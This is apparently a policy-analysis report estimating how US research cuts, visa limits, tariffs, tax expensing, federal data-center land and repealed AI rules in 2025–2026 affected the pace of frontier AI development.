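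Some American university results still reach frontier models quickly. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, a way to compute attention while moving far less data between a chip's processor and its memory. It trained a GPT-2 model up to three times as fast as common software, and AI companies adopted it within about a year. NSF and the National Institutes of Health were among the funders.

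One such result that saved Anthropic 3 percent of its compute spending would be worth about $1.2 billion a year, more than the $933 million that NSF's computing directorate spends. But a company's own engineers might have found the same idea a few months later, in which case the university research only brought the savings a few months sooner. The loss from a cancelled project is also hard to measure, because nobody knows which of 400 missing grants would have produced an advance like FlashAttention.

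### Reinforcement learning as an example

Research can take decades to find wide commercial use, as reinforcement learning did. In this method, a program tries different actions, receives a reward for good results and learns to choose actions that earn more reward. AI companies now use it to make chatbots follow instructions and to train models to reason through hard problems.

| Year | Step | Place | Main funder |
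|---|---|---|---|
| From the late 1970s | Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton develop early algorithms | University of Massachusetts Amherst | US Air Force, with NSF support for Barto's group by the late 1980s |
| 1992 | Ronald Williams publishes REINFORCE, which adjusts a neural network directly toward higher rewards | Northeastern University | NSF |
| 2015 | John Schulman and colleagues make such training more stable | University of California, Berkeley | Military research agencies |
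| 2017 | Schulman and colleagues simplify the method into PPO | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 2022 | OpenAI uses PPO to train ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI |

ChatGPT came out thirty years after the REINFORCE paper and seven years after the Berkeley paper. The Berkeley work led to ChatGPT faster partly because Schulman took the idea with him when he left Berkeley to help found OpenAI. Barto and Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, in March 2025, about six weeks before NSF began its mass cancellations.

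It is harder to say what would have happened without NSF. Sutton published one of the field's central algorithms in 1988 while working for GTE, a telephone company, and IBM used it a few years later to build a famous backgammon program. Chris Watkins developed another at Cambridge in England. The field would have existed without NSF, but probably with fewer people and slower progress. NSF's steady grants mattered most when companies lost interest, because the money let Barto keep training students in a subject that earned almost nothing.

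Reinforcement learning is also an example chosen after it had succeeded. NSF funded many approaches to AI that failed, and a fair estimate of what its funding achieves has to include them.

### Doctoral students

Fewer grants also mean fewer doctoral students. NSF paid about 40,200 graduate students under its 2025 plan and expected to pay 13,000 under its 2027 request. NSF supports only about 4 percent of American graduate students in science and engineering, but its share is surely higher in computing. Agarwal reports that major universities have already admitted fewer doctoral students in important fields. NSF awarded a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before, which partly makes up for the lost grants.

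No frontier laboratory publishes how many of its researchers have American doctorates, so the best available substitute is data on where graduates take jobs. The 2024 AI Index reports that 70.7 percent of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, up from about 41 percent in 2011. Those universities award roughly 2,000 computer science doctorates a year, about a fifth of them in AI, so around 280 new AI PhDs join companies each year.

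If the cuts reduced that number by 20 percent, companies would have 56 fewer new AI PhDs a year, starting around 2031. Only some of the 56 would have joined a frontier laboratory. As with the missing foreign students, the shortage would mostly affect smaller companies and universities.

Researchers can also enter the field without a doctorate in computer science. Only one of the transformer paper's eight authors, Ashish Vaswani, had an American doctorate. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of how models improve with scale and later helped found Anthropic, was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University. The number of physics grants stayed closer to normal in 2026, while mathematics grants fell by more than 30 percent, according to Zhang (2026). The laboratories can therefore recruit from several fields, but NSF cuts affect most of those too.

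### Computers for academics

The administration has protected computing access better than any other part of academic AI. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers free use of computers, data and models from government and companies. The AI Action Plan supported it, and in spring 2026 the head of NSF's computing directorate praised its "continued momentum" (Dolinskaya, 2026). NSF has also announced regional hubs that would give more researchers access to AI computing.

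NSF-funded academic computers are much smaller than commercial ones. DeltaAI, which opened at the University of Illinois in late 2024, has about 600 advanced Nvidia processors. Horizon, at the University of Texas, was designed to have about 4,000. xAI's first Colossus data center started with 100,000. NSF's 2027 request included $81 million for the facility that runs Horizon. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full-size National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would cost $2.6 billion over six years, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

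Academics therefore can't train frontier models, but they can test ideas on small ones, and a good result can reach a company within months. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute, so a small experiment can badly underestimate the ideas that matter most at the frontier. More academic compute would help universities find such ideas, but even a machine ten times the size of DeltaAI would have only about 6,000 processors. Professors would also still need grants to pay the students who use the computers.

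### The return on public research

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate that an extra dollar of accumulated civilian research raises national output by about $1.40 to $2.10 a year, a return of 140 to 210 percent. Most of the gain appears about 8 to 15 years after Congress approves the money. They studied how productivity changed after large shifts in research budgets at five federal agencies since the Second World War, using only shifts that were not a response to the state of the economy.

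If NSF never spent the $1.4 billion it withheld, these estimates would imply an eventual loss of roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year in national output. If it spends the money a year late, the loss is much smaller. The estimates don't measure the effect on AI, because they average over medicine, space and everything else the agencies fund, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the AI industry.

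The delay between funding research and benefiting from it matters more than the exact return. A result that improves productivity in 2036 does not help a company train a model in 2027. Some university research helps sooner, as FlashAttention did, but university grants would not be a government's main way to get the quickest possible gain in AI.

Funding uncertainty does harm even when Congress restores the money. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ of Trump science cuts* (2026) that uncertainty makes the United States less attractive to researchers with other choices. Jonathan Cole of Columbia University described a chilling effect on hiring new professors but saw no "brain drain yet".

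### Whether companies and AI programs can make up the loss

Defenders of the new approach point out that research depends less on the government than it once did. Stone (2026), NSF's acting head, noted in the statement *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that industry and philanthropy play a growing role in basic as well as applied research. In August 2026 NSF also opened 12 competitions worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research. Some of these probably replace older programs, since Stone wrote that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities.

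For frontier AI, the argument about industry is largely right. The main exception is research that companies have little reason to pay for or publish. A company will fund a method that might improve its next model, but probably not a subject like reinforcement learning was in 1990, with benefits that were decades away and open to any competitor. Companies have also become more secretive, so an idea found inside one may take longer to reach the others.

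The administration's budget requests to Congress only partly support its claim that it protects AI. AI is one of two "Frontier Initiatives" in NSF's 2027 request, which would still cut the agency's AI spending from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, or 32 percent. NSF's total budget would fall by 55 percent, so AI's share of it would grow. Some of the AI money would pay for using AI in other sciences rather than for improving AI itself. The Energy Department's request fits the administration's claim better, since it would spare AI and high-performance computing from a $1.1 billion cut to the department's science office.

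Laboratories can also hire the scientists whom universities lose, and there is good evidence that some do. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) found that university researchers whose federal funding fell suddenly were more likely to join an established company and less likely to start a high-technology company, and that they published less. A large AI laboratory could therefore gain staff from the cuts, while the field would see fewer startups and fewer open results.

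An AI company that hires professors may reduce the number of people it can hire later. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that students at those universities later started fewer AI startups. A professor who joins OpenAI in 2026 can contribute to its next model within months, but the students that professor would have trained would not have finished their doctorates until the early 2030s.

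## Policies meant to speed up AI development

The government held back research grants, but it also gave AI companies a large tax cut, offered them federal land, removed AI rules and pressed foreign governments to invest in the United States. The tax cut had the clearest effect. It let the hyperscalers put off billions of dollars in tax, although it lowered the true cost of a server by only about 2 percent. None of the large data centers planned for federal sites was running by late November 2026, and the AI rules that Trump removed had probably never held up a frontier training run. Some of the foreign money is new, but much of it had only been promised.

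### What full expensing is worth

A company that buys servers normally has to deduct their cost from its taxable profit over several years. The law of July 4, 2025 restored full expensing for equipment bought after January 19, 2025, which lets the company deduct the whole cost in the first year. Servers, routers, switches and cooling equipment qualify, according to Quartz.

A 2017 law already let companies deduct a "bonus" share of an asset's price at once and the rest over several years. That share was shrinking every year, to 40 percent in 2025, 20 percent in 2026 and nothing from 2027. The new law's benefit is therefore the difference between full expensing and that schedule.

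The table shows the deductions for $100 of servers bought in 2026. The standard five-year schedule covers six tax years because tax rules treat the servers as bought halfway through the first one. The last two rows use an 8 percent discount rate, at which a dollar next year is worth about 93 cents today.

| Tax year | Standard schedule | Old law, 20% bonus | Full expensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $36.00 | $100.00 |
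| 2 | $32.00 | $25.60 | |
| 3 | $19.20 | $15.36 | |
| 4 | $11.52 | $9.22 | |
| 5 | $11.52 | $9.22 | |
| 6 | $5.76 | $4.61 | |
| Value today of the deductions | $87.62 | $90.10 | $100.00 |
| Value today of the tax saved, at 21% | $18.40 | $18.92 | $21.00 |

Full expensing is therefore worth $2.60 more than the standard schedule and about $2.10 more than the 20 percent bonus. A developer with a 12 percent cost of capital gains more, about $2.90 over the old law, if it owes enough tax to use the deduction.

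The effect on cash is much larger at first. In the first year the company saves $21 in tax instead of $7.56, so it has $13.44 more to spend. It pays the same amount back over the next five years, because it has no deductions left. Amazon said the faster deductions help in the short term but don't change the tax it ultimately pays, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) compare the benefit to an interest-free loan from the tax office. A company that buys more equipment every year can keep deferring tax.

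Full expensing generally doesn't cover data center buildings, which companies still write off over 39 years because the law's new deduction for whole buildings is for factories. Equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify either.

The law also lets developers that borrow deduct more interest. Companies can generally deduct interest only up to 30 percent of their income, but the law lets them calculate that income before subtracting depreciation, which greatly raises the limit for a company with many expensive servers. An economist at EY attributed 90 percent of the law's 2025 corporate tax breaks to this change and the faster deductions, according to Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*.

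### What the hyperscalers saved

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers, paid about $20 billion (26 percent) less income tax in the first year under the law, while their American profits rose by 36 percent. The figures come from the companies' annual reports, using the *Income Taxes* notes for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, except for Meta's 2024 payment, which comes from Accounting Today. They compare 2024 with 2025, except for Microsoft's, which compare the years ending in June 2025 and June 2026.

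| Company | US profit before tax | Income tax paid, all countries | Growth in tax put off on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $61.9 billion → $89.5 billion | $12.3 billion → $8.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $108.1 billion → $143.6 billion | $27.4 billion → $21.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Meta | $66.3 billion → $79.6 billion | $10.6 billion → $7.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $69.2 billion → $103.6 billion | $28.7 billion → $21.2 billion | $12.0 billion |

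The last column is the best guide to the effect of faster deductions. A company that deducts equipment faster for tax than in its accounts records the postponed tax as a liability. That liability grew by about $27 billion at these four companies. The new law did not cause all of this growth. The old law's 40 percent bonus for 2025 would still have let a company deduct $52 of every $100 spent on servers in the first year. The companies were also buying far more equipment, which would have increased their deductions under either law.

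Amazon is the clearest case. Its federal tax payments fell from $7.6 billion to $2.8 billion, and it told investors that the law had "significantly decreased our cash taxes", without saying by how much. *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner, 2026) notes that Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of its depreciation benefit comes from AI equipment.

*Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), from the left-leaning research group ITEP, gives a much larger figure and adds Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase to these four. The $83 billion is a poor measure of what the 2025 law did for AI, because it counts the whole difference between each company's tax and 21 percent of its profit, including older breaks for stock options, exports and research.

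### Research costs

Starting in 2022, the 2017 law made companies spread the deduction for domestic research costs over five years. The 2025 law lets them deduct those costs immediately. At the same tax and discount rates, the change is worth about $3.60 for every $100 of research, more than full expensing is worth for servers.

The new rule on deducting research costs matters most to young companies that spend more on research than they earn. Suppose a startup earns $100 million in its first year and spends $150 million on researchers, for a loss of $50 million. Under the old rule, it could deduct only a tenth of the research cost that year, or $15 million, so it would owe $17.9 million in tax on taxable income of $85 million. Under the new rule, it can deduct the full cost and owes nothing. The $17.9 million could pay for dozens of engineers, including the $100,000 fee for any hired from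 abroad.

This relief does not cover research abroad, so American companies must still deduct its cost over 15 years. As a result, $100 of foreign research costs them about $8.50 more after tax than the same research at home. This discourages them from employing researchers in London or Toronto, which the visa restrictions had given them a reason to do.

Large companies could also deduct what remained of their domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that such retroactive research deductions would save corporations $67 billion in 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The committee also expected companies to save $16 billion in 2025 on equipment they had put into use before the law passed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says*, 2025). Companies had already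 done this research and bought this equipment, so the tax savings could not have encouraged that spending, but they did give companies more cash for new projects.

Meta did not get the full benefit at once. Groz (2026) put its tax break from research deductions at $12.6 billion in 2025, which matches the fall in research costs that Meta had yet to deduct. But Meta's unused losses and tax credits grew by almost $12 billion that year, so much of the saving was not yet cash. A 15 percent minimum tax on large companies' reported profits also limits what Meta can claim. Meta recorded a $15.9 billion charge in 2025, mostly because it expected that tax to keep it from using some of its deductions and credits. The Treasury has since proposed to exempt the retroactive research deductions, which could restore most of the benefit, according to Wamhoff and Gardner.

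### Whether lower taxes bought more compute

AI spending was already rising before companies could react to the law. In the quarter after it passed, capital spending at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was 89 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025). Large chip orders take about half a year to arrive, so the companies must have ordered much of that equipment before July. A few may have ordered it because they expected Congress to act.

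Earlier tax cuts of this kind raised investment. Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) compared industries that benefited a lot from bonus deductions with those that benefited little, and found that the bonus raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10 percent from 2001 to 2004 and 17 percent from 2008 to 2010. Small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and companies responded mainly when the deduction lowered their tax bill immediately. The hyperscalers are the kind of company that responded least, and in 2026 they could not get all the chips they wanted. If the supply of chips is fixed, a tax cut for buyers mostly lets them bid more for the same chips. The tax cut can still shift servers from foreign sites to American ones, because only American sites qualify.

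If $400 billion of the hyperscalers' nearly $700 billion of AI spending in 2026 went to eligible American equipment, the lasting gain over the old law would be about $8.3 billion. That would pay for roughly 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The extra cash in the first year could reach $54 billion, enough for 1.4 gigawatts, if the companies had enough taxable profit to use the deductions.

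The temporary cash from the law became more valuable as the companies' own money ran short. In 2025, Amazon had $11.2 billion left after paying for its equipment. In the twelve months to June 2026, it spent $7.6 billion more than its operations brought in. Amazon can borrow easily, so without the law it would probably have taken on more debt and bought nearly the same number of servers. A heavily indebted developer might have had to build less, but only if it was profitable enough to owe tax.

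OpenAI and Anthropic benefit less directly because they rent much of their compute, and the company that owns the servers takes the deduction. Compute is scarce, so the owner has little reason to pass the saving on to them.

### Data centers on federal land

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million, and for the power plants and lines that serve them. The order offers these projects federal land and a place on a public tracker of permit deadlines. Under the order, agencies should also presume that a federal grant or loan covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a federal environmental review.

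Most data centers stand on private land and need mainly state and local permits, so Trump's executive order on data centers does little for them. Much of the rest of the order depends on new regulations, which take a long time and invite lawsuits, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* warned. Its offer of federal land has attracted the largest projects.

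| Site | Plan | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth site near Piketon, Ohio | Up to 10 gigawatts, of which OpenAI would lease about 8 | County terms still not final on November 18; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts, $100 billion | Developer chosen in July; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Data center with 2 gigawatts of its own power | Developer chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
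| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two sites, of 95 and 150 acres | Energy Department turned down all proposals in August, for now |
| Nine Army bases | Data centers with their own power plants | Army asked for proposals in November |

The first three sites once made nuclear materials. The details come from Forster (2026), *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*; a draft agreement from Pike County (2026); ABC News (2026), *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*; World Nuclear News (2026), *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*; Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*; and Wilkins (2026), *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. Other proposals are at an earlier stage. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counts 17 campuses among the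 35 developments.

Even Piketon, the largest project, may not depend on federal land at first. Forster reports that the developer, SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy, has options to buy more than 1,000 acres of private land around the federal site and has applied to build several data centers there. The company needed a permit from Ohio's environmental agency to fill streams and wetlands. The first 800 megawatts will run mainly on power from the existing grid.

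Some of this would also have happened under the previous policy. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Joe Biden ordered the Energy and Defense Departments to lease land for AI data centers, and he wanted the first ones operating by the end of 2027. Trump revoked that order, which included climate and diversity requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Biden's order also required developers to supply enough new clean power for their data centers. Piketon and Paducah both rely on new gas plants, so dropping that condition probably made them easier to plan, but it has not yet made federal sites faster than private ones.

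### The AI rules that Trump removed

Few federal rules limited AI development when Trump took office in January 2025. On his first day, he repealed Biden's main AI order, from October 2023. The order told companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level few models had reached by January 2025, and to share the results of safety tests. Companies did not need permission to train. Ending these reporting requirements saved very little for a laboratory that spends billions on compute. The repeal also ended the order's instruction to agencies to make visas easier for AI experts to get.

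Biden's rule on chip exports, published in January 2025, would have had more effect. It divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, and countries under arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. The largest American cloud companies could apply to build abroad more freely if they kept at least half of their AI compute at home and no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group.

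The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so its country limits never stopped a shipment. The rule would not have limited chips at American sites, and it might have left more chips for them by reducing foreign demand. But companies that could not find power in the United States would have had fewer places to build abroad. OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, would have needed far more chips than the rule allowed for the United Arab Emirates. Withdrawing the rule could therefore speed up frontier AI once such sites are running.

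State laws have not blocked training runs. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require approval before training. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from the tax bill. Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 could not cancel state laws by itself, but it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

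Supporters of the order have a better argument about future laws. Fifty sets of state rules could become expensive to follow, and some could be much stricter than California's. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from training a model until they had a way to shut it down, but the governor vetoed it. Trump's threats could prevent delays by discouraging similar bills, though the prevented delays would not appear in any data.

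State and local governments have much more power over AI through land use. Both counties around Oak Ridge are adopting two-year bans on new data centers, though these don't apply within the city. In October 2026, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide ban. Trump's December order does little about such bans. It asked for a federal law to override state AI rules, but excluded most state rules on data center construction.

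### Investment that the government arranged

On January 21, 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centers over four years. Builders had started work in 2024 on Stargate's first campus, the gigawatt-scale site in Abilene, Texas, that S&P Global describes. Trump did not create the project, but the announcement may have helped the companies attract lenders.

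The trade and investment deals that followed are larger on paper.

| Partner | Promised amount | What was already planned | What looks new |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | $1.4 trillion over ten years | An Emirati fund had joined Microsoft and BlackRock in an AI infrastructure partnership in 2024 | Access to many more American chips |
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion, later raised to about $1 trillion | Regular purchases of American aircraft, weapons and shares | Chips for Humain, a state AI company |
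| Japan | $550 billion | SoftBank had promised to invest $100 billion in December 2024 | Government-backed loans, including for the Piketon gas plant |
| South Korea | $350 billion | American factories of Korean chip and car makers | Up to $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year |

Some of these sums are hard to believe. The Emirati promise comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output. Japanese officials said in 2025 that only 1 or 2 percent of their $550 billion would be direct investment and the rest loans and guarantees. South Korea set aside $150 billion of its total for shipbuilding.

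The Japanese deal has the clearest link to American AI. Japan agreed to it in return for a 15 percent tariff instead of the 25 percent Trump had threatened, so the money came partly from the same trade policy that raised the cost of other equipment. The first projects, in February 2026, were worth $36 billion, and a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant at Piketon accounted for $33 billion of that, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026). The plant is part of the campus where OpenAI plans to lease data centers. Adding up the Japanese deal, the federal land program and OpenAI's spending plans may therefore count some of the same project three times.

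Gulf states were to send money to the United States and receive chips. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 would have let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers there. The first licenses for the state-backed companies G42 and Humain, which is Saudi, were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for each. The combined 70,000 chips are fewer than the 100,000 xAI used to start its first Colossus data center, though each is considerably faster.

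Whether these exports slow American laboratories depends on who uses the chips. Chips that OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi still serve an American laboratory, and they may get power sooner there. If G42 uses them for its own models, an American developer may have to wait longer for chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, and those chips mostly serve Korean users.

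### The administration's account

The administration credits its policies with the whole investment boom. Trump called faster deductions "the most important thing in the whole tax cut" in a speech on AI policy, Quartz reported. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the federal sites would help the country win the AI race. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives estimates of about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. In late 2025 the White House's list of new investments came to about $9.6 trillion, while Trump spoke of $18 trillion. All private investment in the United States is roughly $5 trillion a year, so either total must include promises for many years ahead and spending that companies would have done anyway.

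Piketon is the administration's best example, because the project combines federal land, Japanese loans and a new power plant. OpenAI's 8 gigawatts there would equal more than a quarter of what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centers to need by late 2027, but the last of that capacity would not arrive until 2032. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts see more pitfalls than promise in such a large gas plant. OpenAI could probably have rented the first 800 megawatts somewhere else. Government help matters more for the later phases, which also depend on SB Energy getting gas turbines that other buyers have been waiting years for.

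## Whether the policies together slowed or sped up frontier AI

Faster tax deductions gave the largest AI developers back much of what the tariffs of 2025 cost them, and both effects were small. For a developer with a fixed budget, the tariffs delay compute by about nine days, and the deductions bring it forward by five or six. The effects of visa limits, research cuts and restrictions on wind and solar power are harder to measure, and most will come later. Together, the policies probably made little difference to the most capable models through December 2026. They could slow frontier AI noticeably in the 2030s if the government keeps them.

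### From lost compute to lost time

Suppose a company's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a policy leaves it with a fraction 1−s of the compute it would otherwise have had. The company still reaches every level of compute, but only after growing by an extra factor of 1/(1−s). The delay is the time that extra growth takes:

delay in years = ln(1/(1−s)) / ln(g)

If a company whose compute grows fourfold a year loses 10 percent of it, the delay is -ln(0.9) / ln(4) = 0.105 / 1.386 = 0.076 years, or 28 days, where ln is the natural logarithm. To fall six months behind, the company would have to lose half its compute.

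Fourfold annual growth is a reasonable middle value. The training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. The same 10 percent loss causes a delay of 35 days at threefold growth and 24 days at fivefold growth. For a company whose compute could grow only as fast as world chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be 42 days.

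Better algorithms shorten the delay caused by a loss of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to compute growing twelvefold a year, so a 10 percent loss causes a delay of only about 15 days. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms. The paper also gives an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. A compute shortage therefore slows algorithmic progress too, which pushes the delay back toward the 28 days it would be without better algorithms.

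The formula works only for a one-time loss. If a policy makes compute grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. A company whose compute growth falls from 4-fold to 3.6-fold a year reaches its first-year target 30 days late and its fifth-year target 150 days late. Epoch AI expected the trillion-dollar cluster to slip from 2030 to 2035, which is an extreme case of the same pattern, though caused by longer construction times rather than policy. The tariffs in force since 2025 mostly cause a one-time loss. A shortage of new power plants, less investment in chip factories or fewer new researchers each year could slow compute growth.

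A late power connection causes a different kind of delay, which ends once the data center opens. Suppose a new data center that would have held a fifth of a company's compute opens three months late. The company is about 59 days behind until the center opens and then catches up, though it can't recover the work it would have done with that compute in those three months.

### What the measures cost and saved

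The table assumes fourfold growth, fixed budgets in dollars, and AI developers that pay the whole of any tariff.

| Policy | Change in cost or budget | When compute or research arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs in force in 2025: 4.5% on the 80% of spending that is imported | Cost up 3.6% | 9 days later |
| Same tariffs, minus an assumed 1% already due before 2025 | Cost up 2.8% | 7 days later |
| Full expensing, lasting value | Cost down 2% | 5 or 6 days sooner |
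| Full expensing, if companies spend all the extra first-year cash on compute | Budget up 8% | 20 days sooner, but temporary |
| Proposed H-1B fee for 240 hires a year at Anthropic | Cost up 0.06% | 4 hours later |
| Loss of 1% to 10% of a laboratory's researchers | | 1 to 12 days later, for better algorithms |
| Fewer university research grants | | No defensible number |
| 25% tariff on all chips and servers, never imposed | Cost up 15.6% | 38 days later |

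The 4.5 percent is Waugh's effective rate for AI-related goods, and the 15.6 percent is CCIA's estimate. Waugh's rate includes older duties, such as those on Chinese goods and steel from Trump's first term. Tariffs on all US imports averaged between 2 and 3 percent in 2024, and most computers entered duty-free, so 1 percent is a plausible guess for AI-related goods that year. After subtracting that 1 percent from Waugh's rate, the effects of tariffs and expensing differ by only a day or two, which is less than the likely error in either number.

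Even seven days is probably too high, because the 80 percent import share comes from computing equipment, and builders also pay for land and local labor. In the earlier example, duties and higher domestic prices delay a 100-megawatt site by three to eight days. That estimate covers part of the same tariff bill as the nine days, so adding the two would count that part twice.

The 8 percent is the $54 billion of extra first-year cash divided by the hyperscalers' nearly $700 billion of AI spending in 2026. That temporary cash matters most to companies short of money.

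The most doubtful assumption is that budgets are fixed. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, tariffs and tax cuts mostly change prices, so both have little effect on the industry's total compute. The largest laboratories can also outbid other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of AI compute in 2025. If they had 25 percent, they could make up for a 3.6 percent loss in total compute by raising their share to 25.9 percent.

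### How much researchers matter beside compute

The harm from visa limits depends on how easily a lab can replace the people it can't hire with more compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Replacement is easy if the elasticity is well above 1, but near zero the lab needs both inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one limits its progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought more of it per employee. When compute was measured by its total amount, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute could easily replace staff. When it was measured by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run,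 the estimate was −0.10, not statistically different from zero. Frontier models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper.

The data aren't sufficient to determine which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Their result still holds if the true ratio was a different constant, but they acknowledge that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The 90 percent figure for OpenAI's experiments suggests that the true ratio was very different from a third by 2024.

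If laboratories need compute and researchers in fixed proportions, the effect of losing staff depends on which of the two is scarce. A laboratory short of chips loses little when a researcher can't get a visa, because the rest of the staff are already waiting for compute. A laboratory short of researchers that loses 10 percent of them could lose up to 10 percent of its research, and more chips would not help. Compute was scarce in 2026, so the visa limits probably did less harm that year than they would have if chips had been plentiful.

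Cunningham and colleagues describe a simpler way to estimate how much each input contributes. If a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending shows how much output changes with a small change in that input. They cite an estimate that researcher pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. By this method, losing 5 percent of its researchers would reduce a laboratory's research effort by about 1.7 percent. They also assume that algorithms have improved about threefold a year and that research effort has grown at the same rate, so that loss would delay better algorithms by about six days. The table's range of 1 to 12 days uses the same method.

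That range applies only to average researchers. A laboratory that lost the people who would invent the next transformer would lose far more. On the other hand, the one-third figure dates from 2024, and pay is probably a smaller share now because spending on compute has grown enormously since then. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. At that pace, hiring makes up a 5 percent shortfall in 17 to 27 days, as long as enough qualified people are available.

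No similar estimate is defensible for the cuts to university research, because nobody knows what the missing NSF grants would have produced.

AI agents are making it easier to substitute compute for some researchers. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use agents. Among delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may explain only part of the gain.

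The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, the $100,000 visa fee would pay for only about 42 days of one researcher's agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many researchers now value agents more than a large part of their team.

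Agents replace some kinds of work much better than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, though OpenAI's agent Codex helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

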